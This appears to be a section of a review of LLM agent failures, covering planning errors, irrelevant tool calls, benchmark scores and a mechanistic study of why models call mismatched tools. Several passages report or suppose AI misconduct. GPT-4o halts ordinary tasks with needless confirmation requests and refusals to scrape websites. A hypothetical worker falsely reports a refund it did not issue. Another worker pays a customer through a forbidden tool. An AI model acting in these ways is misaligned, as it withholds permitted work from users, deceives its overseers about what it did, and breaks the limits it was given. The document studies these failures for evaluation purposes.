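Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, studied failures in actual runs of agent systems. They used 34 programming tasks with answers that software could check. The tasks involved extracting data from websites, analysing data or handling files. They tested three open-source frameworks for building agent systems (TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen), each with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. In their scheme, a planner divides the request into steps, a code generator writes a program for each step, and an executor runs the program and reports back. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed.

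Three of the authors read the logs and sorted the failures by phase: planning, execution and the final response. They found three kinds of planning failure:

- Improper task decomposition: the steps are logically wrong or do not suit the task.
- Failed self-refinement: the planner does not learn from an error and assigns the same failing subtask again, sometimes in an endless loop.
- Unrealistic planning: the steps look plausible, but the agents that receive them cannot carry them out.

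Unrealistic planning violates the ability condition, while improper decomposition could violate any of the four conditions. Failed self-refinement differs because the original plan may have been reasonable given the information available to the planner. Once a step has failed, however, the error message becomes part of K, and a new plan that repeats the step conflicts with the evidence that the worker cannot do it.

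The *Agent Planning Benchmark* reports later figures on how often models call a broken tool again when the best response is to switch to a substitute. The worst models did this often. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the call in 24% of cases, GPT-5 in 6% and Gemini 3 Pro in under 1%. The tests cover only the step straight after an error, so they don't measure whether a model would get stuck in a longer loop.

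Lu and colleagues illustrate the most common planning failure with a user who asked an agent to check whether two quantities had a linear relationship. The task description already specified linear analysis, but the planner added a step asking the user to confirm this method, and work stopped until someone replied.

Whether the extra question is a logical planning error depends on whether anyone is there to answer it. If the user is present and says yes, the plan still produces the right result and the question is only inefficient. In an unattended run, no reply arrives, so the next step lacks an input and the plan fails. A shop employee may welcome a question before the system refunds a large order, but the mistake here was asking about something the user had already settled.

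Lu and colleagues classify such failures inconsistently. They list the needless question as a planning failure, but when they compare the two models, they write that GPT-4o produced valid plans and then halted, sometimes asking for extra confirmation and sometimes refusing to collect data from websites. GPT-4o completed 46 of its 102 runs and GPT-4o mini completed 54, and they attribute the larger model's disadvantage to this "overthinking". The result is weak evidence about stronger models in general because it comes from only 34 tasks and two models from the summer of 2024.

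### Wrong dependencies and badly sized steps

Whether a subtask meets the inputs condition depends on the order in which subtasks run, and a planner can get that order wrong even if its plan includes every necessary subtask. Many systems represent the order as a graph, where an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second must wait for the first. The harness can start any subtask whose predecessors have all finished, so independent subtasks can run at the same time.

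In a proposal for a harness called Graph Harness, Wei analyses what happens when the planner draws this graph incorrectly. The harness finalises the graph before a run and checks each subtask's output against a "contract", a description of what the output must contain. In the main example, a system repairs a fault in a program's login code. It searches two parts of the program, reads a file from each, analyses the cause, tries two alternative patches, runs tests and updates the documentation.

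| Fault in the plan | Example | What happens during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | The analysis does not wait for one of the two files | The analysis lacks an input and should fail its contract check |
| Spurious dependency | One search waits for the other, although they are independent | Nothing fails, but the run takes longer |
| Wrong kind of join | The tests wait for both patches to succeed, although either would do | The harness keeps retrying a patch it doesn't need, and may eventually request a new plan |
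| Steps too fine | Finding, opening and reading a file are three subtasks | Nothing fails, but each extra step adds overhead |
| Steps too coarse | One subtask covers both searches | The searches cannot run in parallel, and if the subtask fails, the cause is unclear |

Of these, only the missing dependency and the wrong join produce errors that the harness could detect. The others make a plan slower or harder to debug, and Graph Harness cannot correct them without a new plan. They are logical planning errors only if the requirement includes a deadline or a budget, because otherwise the plan would still meet it.

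Wei has not built the system or run experiments, and may be too optimistic about missing dependencies. A conventional program usually crashes when an input file is missing, but a language model that receives one file instead of two can write a confident analysis of the one it has. That analysis would meet a contract that requires only "a root cause". The contract has to require evidence from both files to catch the mistake.

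The refund contains a dependency that would be even harder to notice. Suppose the plan lets the refund and the customer's message run at the same time. The message worker needs no data from the refund worker to write "We have refunded your order", and `send_message` works whether or not the refund succeeds. If the refund fails, the customer has a false message and the harness has recorded no error in the messaging step. The missing precondition is that the refund has succeeded, which is a fact about the world rather than data the worker needs to write the message.

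The right size for a subtask is also less obvious in a planner-worker system than in Wei's graph. Every division adds a handover at which information can get lost. If the shop gives the date check, refund and message to one worker, the order's date stays in that worker's context. With three workers, the date has to pass through a report and a new assignment before it reaches the refund worker. But three workers make it easier to find the step that failed, and the developer can give each one only the tool it needs.

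### Plans for contact-centre questions

Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, tested how well models divide up questions about customer calls. They used real questions from customers of Observe.AI, which makes contact-centre software, and three tools. One tool turns a question into a database query, one searches call transcripts, and one has a language model combine or reformat earlier results.

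Their notation is close to the one used above. A plan is a sequence of steps sₖ = (tₖ, pₖ, Dₖ), where tₖ is a tool, pₖ is an instruction for the tool (not a precondition), and Dₖ is the set of earlier steps that sₖ depends on. Because Dₖ can contain only earlier steps, a plan can't have circular dependencies.

One question asks for a comparison of two quality scores, for professionalism and for following resolution procedures. It covers only unresolved calls in which the customer's mood went from negative to positive. The reference plan has six steps:

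1. Find the unresolved calls in the database.
2. Search the transcripts of those calls for the change of mood.
3. Extract the identifiers of the matching calls.
4. Get the scores for resolution procedures from the database.
5. Get the scores for professionalism from the database.
6. Compare the two sets of scores.

Steps 4 and 5 both depend on step 3 and can run in parallel. The plan needs both data tools because the database records whether a call was resolved, but only the transcript shows the change of mood.

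Nathan and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 questions and scored each plan in two ways. The more detailed method has seven measures. Query adherence measures whether a perfect execution of the plan would fully answer the question, which is nearly the test for a logical planning error. The other six cover the match between tools and instructions, the format, whether each step is a single executable operation, dependencies, redundancy, and whether the plan uses both data tools when the question needs both.

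The models were better at ordering steps than at choosing tools. With the standard prompt, they averaged 93% of the available marks for dependencies and 81% for query adherence, but 71% for using both data tools where necessary and 69% for matching tools to instructions. Questions with several parts were harder than simple ones, and plans with more than four steps were harder than shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total, 84.8 out of 100, with a prompt that also showed how earlier plans had improved through successive revisions. None of the models in the study was still new when the paper appeared.

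The other scoring method compares the whole plan with a reference plan, and it ranks the models very differently. With the standard prompt, o3-mini ranked first, with 49.75% of its plans in the top two of seven quality bands. It ranked thirteenth of 14 under the detailed method, mainly because it lost marks for format, for steps that were not single operations and for using only one of the data tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest detailed score, but only 19.8% of its plans were in the top two bands. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for both methods.

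Neither method runs the plans, so Nathan and colleagues ran a small comparison of three versions of their system on 200 questions, with a judge model scoring the final answers. The version that executed human-written plans had a win rate of 58.7%, the version with no plan had 42.75%, and the version with plans written by a language model had 33.33%. This supports the idea that better plans lead to better answers. It also means that a system following a poor plan can do worse than one with no plan.

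### Testing order and timing with a constraint solver

An early method avoided judge models by using requests whose constraints were known exactly. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents PDoctor, a program that generates ordering rules and turns them into ordinary English. One rule might be "network diagnosis comes after network status check", or a₁ > a₂, where a₁ is the position of the diagnosis in the sequence and a₂ is that of the check. Before using a request, PDoctor runs Z3, a logical constraint solver, to confirm that at least one order satisfies every rule.

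The agent then receives the request and a set of mock tools. Each mock tool only logs its name and reports success, so the log shows the order of the calls. PDoctor puts that order into the formulas and reports a planning error if any of them is false. PDoctor found thousands of erroneous plans in tests of three agent frameworks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

PDoctor achieves this precision by testing only a narrow kind of planning. Every task in a request corresponds to exactly one tool, because Ji and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that an agent would have to divide up. PDoctor can therefore detect when an agent breaks an ordering rule, but not when it omits a subtask that the request didn't name. It also judges the agent's tool calls rather than a written plan, so it relies on the mock tools being too simple for many execution errors to occur.

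In a more difficult version, the agent must choose when to start each task, and learns how long a task takes only after finishing it. In one example, a network speed test has to take place before 15:00, after a diagnosis. An agent that starts the diagnosis at 14:00 discovers that it takes two hours and can no longer meet the deadline. It should then stop, ask to start again and choose an earlier time. The first schedule was compatible with everything the agent knew, but it failed the compliance condition because it did not work for every duration that was still possible.

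### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A constraint solver can check only the rules it is given. Suppose a user asks a travel system for a day in Rome with a museum visit, lunch and a concert. The developer has prompted the planner to divide each request into subtasks and assign them, but has given it no rules about how the subtasks must fit together. The planner assigns one booking to each of three workers, who return a museum ticket for 10:00 to 12:30, a restaurant table at 12:30 and a concert seat at 14:00. All three fit the user's budget, but the restaurant is 40 minutes from the museum, so a user who stays at the museum until 12:30 will be late for lunch.

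Each worker completed its subtask as written, and the itinerary broke no limit that the user or developer stated. But nobody could follow it, because the plan left no time for travel between bookings. Only the planner could have detected the need for these gaps, since each worker had information about only one booking.

This is a logical planning error, because an itinerary has to be physically possible whether or not the user says so. If a reviewer includes only the limits stated in the request in C, the plan meets all four conditions and the check doesn't detect the error. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, E3 covers only explicit constraints, so the grader would have to record the missing travel time as some other error or overlook it.

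The developer can repair this plan by adding a sentence to the planner's prompt telling it to leave enough time to travel between consecutive bookings. The plan then needs a subtask that finds the travel times, and the restaurant worker has to wait for the result. Cursor similarly listed the libraries that its browser-building agents could not use.

Developers often discover an unstated rule only after a plan has broken it. For example, the shop's request omits the rule that the order should be refunded only once. A plan in which the worker repeats `issue_refund` until it receives a confirmation meets every stated limit, but the worker refunds the customer twice if the first confirmation gets lost.

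## Calls to tools that do not fit the task

A plan can meet all four conditions and still fail because a worker calls an irrelevant tool, such as `send_message` when the subtask is to issue a refund. Researchers measure how often models make such calls in two situations. In the first, no listed tool can do the job, so the model should not call any. In the second, the list includes the right tool along with irrelevant ones.

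### When no supplied tool fits

The usual measure is the irrelevance test, one of the tool-calling tests in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a request and a tool that cannot satisfy it, and any tool call counts as an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example. A user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, and the only tool is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a person's weight in kilograms and height in metres.

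The request includes a height, so a model could enter 5 for the height and 10 for the weight. The tool call would have the correct format, and the harness would return a body mass index of 0.4, which has nothing to do with the triangle. To pass, the model only has to reply in text, for example by explaining that the tool doesn't fit or by working out the area itself.

As Ye and colleagues point out, a model that never called a tool would get a perfect score on this test. They gave its 240 questions to eight small open models from 2024 and 2025. The best model made a wrong call on 37 questions (15%) and the worst on 215 (90%).

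Larger models do better but still make many of these calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) reported that leading models averaged 80.2% on the irrelevance test and open models 62.5%. The leading models therefore called an irrelevant tool about one time in five. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Zeng and colleagues measured unnecessary calls separately, by giving models a code-running tool for school-level maths problems. The models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per problem on problems they could usually solve unaided. Having the tool lowered the leading models' average accuracy on these problems from 93.2% to 86.4%.

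### How far to trust the irrelevance scores

The harness, the software around a model, can change the model's score considerably. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several benchmarks in one common harness and compared the results with the published ones. On the irrelevance test, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 93.7% to 77.7%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed at about 80%. A gap of several points between two papers may therefore come from their harnesses.

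BFCL also has an opposite test, relevance, in which a suitable tool is available and the model should make a call. The table shows both scores for four models that Zhu and colleagues tested and for Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model. Granite's scores appear in *TOUMAII* (November 2026), a paper about training data for tool calling.

| Model | Irrelevance: rightly makes no call (%) | Relevance: rightly makes a call (%) | Source |
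|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 76.0 | 81.3 | *TOUMAII* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5 | 75.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.0 | 43.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 75.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.7 | 37.5 | Zhu and colleagues |

On the relevance test, GPT-5-mini failed to make a call in more than half of the cases that needed one, so some of the correct refusals behind its 73.0% may reflect a general reluctance to use tools. Qwen3-235B did badly on both tests, so reluctance cannot be its only problem. The relevance scores are rough. They are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test has only 16 questions and that one answer changes a score by about 6 points.

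The irrelevance score combines results from two sets of questions. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for an evaluation program, lists 240 questions in the standard set and 884 in a "live" set, which draws on requests from real users. *TOUMAII* takes the unweighted average of the two results, so each standard question counts more than three times as much as a live one.

Developers can change the score considerably through training. *TOUMAII* reports eight further versions of Granite, each trained on a different set of 50,000 examples. Four scored between 75% and 78% on irrelevance, and the other four between 65% and 70%. The second group scored only one sixteenth higher on relevance, a single step on that measure.

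*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that, after extra training, called tools that matched a request's topic but not its purpose. When the researchers added examples of such near misses to the training, the model's irrelevance score rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, about where it had been before any extra training. The change also made the model less reliable at asking for confirmation before it used unfamiliar tools. The developers of the open model family Apertus instead added tool lists to training conversations in which no tool was called. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the smaller Apertus model's score was nearly double its predecessor's.

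A harder BFCL test comes closer to failure C, in which `issue_refund` is missing. The benchmark gives the model a conversation with several requests and a set of working tools, but withholds one tool that the task needs. *Asking Earns Nothing* (October 2026) scores seven models on whether they act or hold back at the right time. GPT-5.4 scored 79.7%, Qwen3.8-Max 74.6% and the small Gemma 4 E4B 65.5%. Most of the models did somewhat better when the user had left out information than when a tool was missing.

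Some calls that BFCL counts as errors in this test achieve the user's goal in another way. Giving credit for these workarounds raised the seven models' scores by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Whether a workaround deserves credit depends on the rules. At the shop, paying the customer through `transfer_funds` would break a rule.

### When the right tool is on the list

A body-mass tool is an obvious mismatch for a geometry question, but in most real systems the tool list includes the right tool and several that resemble it. To test this, Sun and colleagues added 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 irrelevant tools to 150 whole-plan tasks and 150 step-wise tasks from their *Agent Planning Benchmark*. Each task appears once with each number of added tools, which gives 750 whole-plan cases and 750 step-wise cases.

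The table shows the whole-plan results for 7 of the 12 models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Correct plans, original tools (%) | Correct plans, with added tools (%) | Change (points) | Uses of added tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | −22.0 | 115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 40.2 | −13.1 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | −12.3 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | −7.3 | 46 |
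| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 21.4 | −5.3 | 77 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 30.7 | 29.7 | −1.0 | 73 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 22.3 | 23.4 | +1.1 | 80 |

GPT-5 lost 22.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3. Some weaker models barely changed, though they were not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant tools. InternVL3.5-241B used irrelevant tools 80 times, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but most of its plans were already wrong, so a further mistake could not lower their score. GPT-4o lost 5.3 points, which is a fifth of its correct plans.

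Strict grading may exaggerate GPT-5's drop, since the grader scored the clownfish plan 0 because of one needless lookup. If the grader failed every plan that used an added tool, and GPT-5's 115 uses of added tools were counted across all 750 plans, those failures could account for at most 15 points of the 22-point drop.

Gemini 2.5 Flash used an added tool only 27 times, so strict grading can explain less than 4 points of its 13.1-point drop. The longer tool list seems to have made its plans worse even when it didn't call any of the added tools. Chance may explain part of the rest of the drop, since each model's original score comes from only 150 plans.

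The added tools did much less harm when models chose only their next few actions. GPT-5 lost 6.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.9, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 2.9. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of choices. A whole plan requires many choices before any result comes back, and one bad choice can spoil the steps that depend on it.

### Irrelevant tools that share data with useful ones

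Some irrelevant tools do more harm than others. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* by Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), models had to find the value of one variable by calling a chain of functions. A program generated the functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, so the models could not have seen the tasks in training. Each function takes certain types of input and returns one three-digit number, which another function may need as input. If a model enters a wrong value, the function returns a random number instead of an error message.

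Maekawa and colleagues then added up to 40 irrelevant functions of two kinds. "Connected" functions, unlike "disconnected" ones, share a type of data with the functions the model needs, so the model can pass them values it has just found. In the shop, a tool that returns a customer's loyalty points would be connected because it could take the customer number that `lookup_order` returns, even though the points are irrelevant to a refund.

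Connected functions did the most harm to most of the seven models tested. The effect of disconnected functions varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them than with no extra functions, but GPT-5 did better. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may have led GPT-5 to reason more carefully about its calls, but they did not test this.

One failed GPT-5 run shows how an irrelevant call can ruin a later step. The model called a needed function, `func_hoj`, correctly on its fifth call. Its seventh and eighth calls were to two irrelevant functions, `func_pbb` and `func_ped`. It then called another needed function with the number from `func_pbb` instead of the correct one it already had from `func_hoj`.

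Such mix-ups suggest that keeping track of results is part of the problem. When every function also returned a list of all the values found so far, which added no new information, GPT-5's success rate on tasks with connected functions and five necessary calls rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

Calls to nonexistent tools made up 2.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in this experiment and 0.0% of the other six models' errors. Most errors came from using a variable before finding its value.

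### Failing to choose a useful tool already found

Some systems have too many tools to describe in one prompt, so the model has to search for them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each task requires at least five different tools. At each turn the model can search for tools, call one it has found, or answer. A search returns up to 30 tools, some of them labeled unreliable in their descriptions.

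Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. Liu and colleagues examined the failed runs of GPT-5.4 and three other models, counting a tool call as progress if it produced a new value needed for at least one valid route to the answer. Before 78.0% of the calls that made no progress, the model had already found at least one tool that would have helped, so a failure to find useful tools can explain at most 22% of these calls.

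The models tended to use the tools they had found most recently. About 74% of the calls that made no progress used tools from recent searches, although the useful tool was often one the model had found earlier. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in recent search results after the model had gone wrong, and the models often still didn't choose it.

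The 78.0% includes unnecessary calls as well as irrelevant ones, because a second call to a suitable tool also makes no progress. It returns a value that the model already has.

In a harder version of the benchmark, the search replaces some needed tools with faulty or misleading ones. For example, a model that looks for `get_refund_status` may find only `get_order_status`, which takes the same order number but returns different information. Such lookalikes caused less trouble than silent failures. Every model in this comparison was least accurate when tools failed silently, for instance by returning "tuna" as a refund's status. When Liu and colleagues blocked all but the longest route to each answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4%.

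### How small error rates accumulate

A model that rarely chooses the wrong tool can still do so in many of its longer runs. Suppose a run requires m choices of tool, each of which goes wrong with probability p. If the choices are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, they are all correct with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability that at least one goes wrong is

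1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.03, the formula gives these results:

| Choices in the run (m) | Chance of at least one wrong choice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 100 | 95% |

To keep the chance below 5% over ten choices, a developer would need a model that goes wrong only about once in 200 choices.

In practice the choices are rarely independent. A model that misreads one tool's description may choose that tool every time a similar subtask comes up, and one mistake may lead to the next, so the wrong choices cluster in fewer runs. At an error rate of 3%, 100 runs of ten choices each contain about 30 wrong choices. If these are independent, about 26 runs have at least one, but the same 30 could affect as few as three runs or as many as 30. The formula's 26% is therefore close to the highest value possible for that average error rate, and the true figure could be much lower.

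The formula's result can also be far too low if p comes from an easier setting than the run itself. A short test measures choices made with a fresh context, while a model late in a long run has more earlier results in its context and perhaps more tools to choose from. If the error rate is 3% for the first five choices and 10% for the next five, the chance of at least one wrong choice is 49%.

If each necessary call succeeded independently and at a constant rate, doubling the number of calls would square the overall success rate. Maekawa and colleagues report some success rates that are higher than this formula predicts and others that are lower. Their figures reflect every kind of failure, including wrong choices of tool.

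| Necessary calls | GPT-5, actual | GPT-5, predicted from the row above | Gemini 2.5 Pro, actual | Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | – | 46.5% | – |
| 10 | 38.2% | 53% | 14.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 15% | 6.0% | 2% |

Both models did worse than predicted when the number of calls rose from 5 to 10, which suggests that each call became harder. From 10 to 20, GPT-5 matched the prediction and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain Gemini's result, since a model can keep succeeding on the easy tasks after it starts failing nearly all the others.

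A wrong choice does not always make a run fail, because the model may notice it and recover. In *PlanBench-XL*, 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs made some progress, then went off course and never made progress again. Liu and colleagues analysed only failed runs here, so this figure does not measure how often recovery works. It excludes runs in which the model chose a wrong tool, recovered and answered correctly.

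### Tool choice inside a worker

In most of these tests, a single model reads the user's request and chooses the tools. The whole-plan part of the *Agent Planning Benchmark* has a planner that also writes every tool call. Few tests examine the tool choices of a worker that has received a subtask from a planner and may never have seen the original request.

Choosing the right tool could be easier for a worker because a developer can give it only two or three. It could also be harder because the worker relies on the planner's wording. If the subtask is "deal with the complaint about order 4417", `send_message` is a reasonable choice, even though the user wanted a refund. An evaluator would count that call as irrelevant if they compared it with the user's request, but not if they compared it with the subtask.

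The irrelevance test is also incomplete because it checks only that a model with no suitable tool makes no call, not whether its report is true. Suppose the planner assigns the refund to a worker that has only `send_message`. The worker would pass if it reported that it cannot issue refunds, but it would also pass if it falsely reported that it had issued one. After the false report, the planner would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

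Even tests with several agents may not record irrelevant calls. Zhu and colleagues ran seven benchmarks, including a multi-agent one, and sorted failed runs by cause. Their category for tool-calling errors covers malformed calls and calls to nonexistent tools, and it accounts for 12.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 13.6% of Qwen3-235B's. If a worker made a well-formed call to a real tool that could not do its subtask, the failure would have to go into another category, such as faulty reasoning.

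## Why a model calls a tool that cannot do the job

A model may call a body-mass calculator to find the area of a triangle even though the calculator's description in its prompt contains enough information to avoid the mistake. The best-supported explanation is that details in the request happen to fit the tool's parameters. Other possible causes are training that teaches models to reason at length and rewards based only on the final answer, but much of the evidence for these involves nonexistent or unnecessary tools rather than irrelevant ones.

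### Requests that fit the wrong tool

In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B calls a body-mass tool and enters a triangle's height as a person's height.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structural alignment bias" for a model's tendency to call a tool when the details in a request can fill the tool's parameters, even if the tool doesn't do what the user asked. In the paper's main example, a user asks whether the game "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool is `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, which has two parameters, `game_title` and `region`. The request supplies both, so the model can make a valid call, but the answer would be about the wrong shop. The model should instead reply that it has no suitable tool.

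To define the bias, let t be a tool with a function fₜ and a set of parameters Pₜ. Let q be a request with a goal g_q and a set of details A_q that could serve as parameter values.

- Semantic irrelevance: fₜ ≢ g_q, meaning that the tool's function does not help achieve the user's goal.
- Structural alignment: b = 1 if the details in A_q and the parameters in Pₜ can be paired one to one, with each detail a valid value for its parameter. Otherwise b = 0.

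In the example, the tool's function fₜ is checking Nintendo Switch games and the user's goal g_q is checking PlayStation games, so the tool is semantically irrelevant. The details in A_q are the title and "Canadian", which match the parameters `game_title` and `region`, so b = 1. The definition treats "PlayStation" as part of the goal. If it counted as a detail, no parameter would match it and b would be 0.

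The decision to call the tool should depend only on whether its function fₜ serves the goal g_q. A model has the bias if changing b changes its decision while fₜ and g_q stay the same.

The bias could contribute to failure A, in which the worker pays the customer through `transfer_funds`. Suppose `transfer_funds` takes an amount, a recipient and a reference, while `issue_refund` takes only an order number. If the planner writes "Refund $60 to customer 881 for order 4417", the forbidden tool would look like the better match because it has a parameter for all three details.

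Failure A differs from the PlayStation case because `transfer_funds` is forbidden rather than irrelevant. A purely irrelevant tool would be a function that takes an order number and an amount and charges the customer's card. The same details would fit its parameters, but the customer would pay twice.

### What SABEval measured

Earlier tests mostly gave the model a request and a randomly chosen tool, according to Liu and colleagues. A random tool usually has the wrong function and the wrong parameters, so a model can pass by noticing only that the parameters don't fit. They built a dataset, SABEval, in which the parameters always fit and the function is always wrong:

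1. They took tools from BFCL and another tool-calling benchmark, ACEBench, and replaced the subject of each with a blank. This gave 101 templates, such as a tool that checks whether a game for some platform is on sale.
2. They filled each blank in several ways to make "sibling" tools, which have identical parameters but cannot do each other's jobs.
3. GPT-4o wrote requests for each sibling that gave a value for every parameter.
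4. They paired each request with the wrong sibling. Ten pairings per template and five requests per pairing gave 5,050 samples.

No sample includes a suitable tool, so every call is an error. Liu and colleagues counted a call whenever the model's most likely first token was the one that opens a tool call. They then made harder versions by adding up to four parameters to each tool and matching details to each request. These are the percentages of samples in which each model made a wrong call:

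| Model | Random tool | Matching parameters | Four more matching parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

ToolACE and Watt-Tool are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in tool calling, so their different results suggest that training affects the size of the bias. Liu and colleagues read the full replies to the 5,050 original samples and found no calls to nonexistent tools, so the results concern only irrelevant tools.

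The near-zero rates for random tools are much lower than the error rates on BFCL's irrelevance test, possibly because some of BFCL's mismatched tools share details with the request, as the body-mass tool does.

### Changing one parameter

A Nintendo tool is closer in topic to a PlayStation question than a random tool is, so the first two columns of results don't prove that matching parameters cause the extra calls. To separate the effect of parameters from that of topic, Liu and colleagues changed the parameters while keeping the request and the tool's function the same.

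The main version of this experiment replaced one parameter with another. For the game tool, `region` became `include_dlc`, which sets whether to include downloadable extras. "Canadian" no longer fits any parameter, and the request doesn't specify whether to include extras. The tool is as irrelevant as before, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 53.4% to 23.2%. Watt-Tool's rate fell by 83% of its original value. These tests used the version of SABEval with one added parameter.

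A model might refuse the altered tool only because it lacks a value for `include_dlc`, without noticing any mismatch. But when Liu and colleagues removed a parameter instead, which left no missing value to ask about, Qwen3-8B's call rate still fell to 26.1%. Adding a parameter that the request didn't fill reduced it only to 46.2%. Request details that don't fit any parameter therefore seem to deter this model from calling a tool more than unfilled parameters do.

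This is causal evidence, because only the parameters changed. But a complete match is not the whole cause, since Qwen3-8B still called the wrong tool in nearly a quarter of cases when a parameter was substituted. The related topic and the remaining matching parameters could both have contributed to those calls.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models call a tool with matching parameters simply because its description is more like the request. They moved details from the parameters into the description, for instance by changing a tool that recommends sandals for a given gender into one that recommends men's sandals. This made the description more similar to the request, but the models made fewer wrong calls. With four parameters moved, Qwen3-14B's rate of wrong calls fell from 90.4% to 71.0%.

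### Two competing pathways

Liu and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the bias. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. An attention weight, α, sets how much information a head carries between two positions.

They first defined a score for the model's preference between calling and refusing:

m = log P(call) − log P(refusal)

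P(call) is the probability that the reply opens with a tool call, and P(refusal) is the probability of the most likely first word of a refusal, such as "I" or "The". A weight's importance is how much m would fall if the weight were set to zero. Testing every weight separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated importance as α × ∂m/∂α, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

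A weight can matter for reasons unrelated to the bias, so they compared pairs of cases:

- To find where the model checks the tool's function, they took requests that it had correctly refused and replaced the irrelevant tool with the right one, so that it made a call. Weights that supported refusal in the original case, but did so less after the change, form the "semantic pathway".
- To find where the model matches details to parameters, they took wrong calls and substituted one parameter, so that the model refused. Weights that supported the call in the original case, but did so less after the change, form the "structural pathway".

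In Qwen3-8B, each pathway consisted of the 23 strongest connections. The structural pathway was stronger and the semantic pathway weaker when the model made a wrong call than when it refused. The same shift occurred as the number of matching parameters rose.

Those comparisons show only correlations, so Liu and colleagues also changed the pathways directly by multiplying the attention weights by different factors. Strengthening the semantic pathway led to fewer wrong calls, and strengthening the structural pathway led to more, which is causal evidence that both influence the model's decision.

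The location of the pathways varied across models. The structural pathway drew heavily on the prompt's instructions for formatting a tool call in the Qwen3 models, but not in ToolACE or Watt-Tool, so those instructions can't be a general cause of the bias.

### Rebalancing the pathways

To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues strengthened the semantic pathway and weakened the structural one. They chose the factors on one set of tool templates and tested them on another. The table gives the percentage of wrong calls on the test set before and after this change:

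| Model | Matching parameters, before | After | Four more matching parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 8.3 | 89.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 82.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4 | 5.6 | 91.0 | 21.2 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0 | 3.4 | 68.0 | 11.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 12.7 |

Across all five versions of the dataset, wrong calls fell by an average of 45.6 percentage points, or about 80%. The models' accuracy on two ordinary tool-calling tests changed by at most 4 points. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't use it on models available only through a company's servers.

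Adding "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt was much less effective, reducing wrong calls by an average of 11.2 points. Adding an example of a correct refusal, with its tool definition, raised Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 63.7%, perhaps because the example gave the model another set of matching details and parameters to read. Further training on SABEval examples reduced the rate to 1.4%, but the test used the same kind of examples as the training.

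### Larger models and reasoning mode

The five main models are small, and Liu and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it replies. They also report tests of both model size and reasoning.

Larger models did not reliably make fewer wrong calls. On the version of SABEval with one added parameter, Qwen3-32B made wrong calls in 62.2% of cases, slightly more than the 4B and 14B models and well above the 8B model's 53.4%. Substituting a parameter reduced the 32B model's rate to 34.5%, so its decisions also depended on whether the parameters matched.

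Reasoning reduced calls to the wrong tool but did not eliminate them. On samples from ten of the templates, turning it on lowered the rate of wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B.

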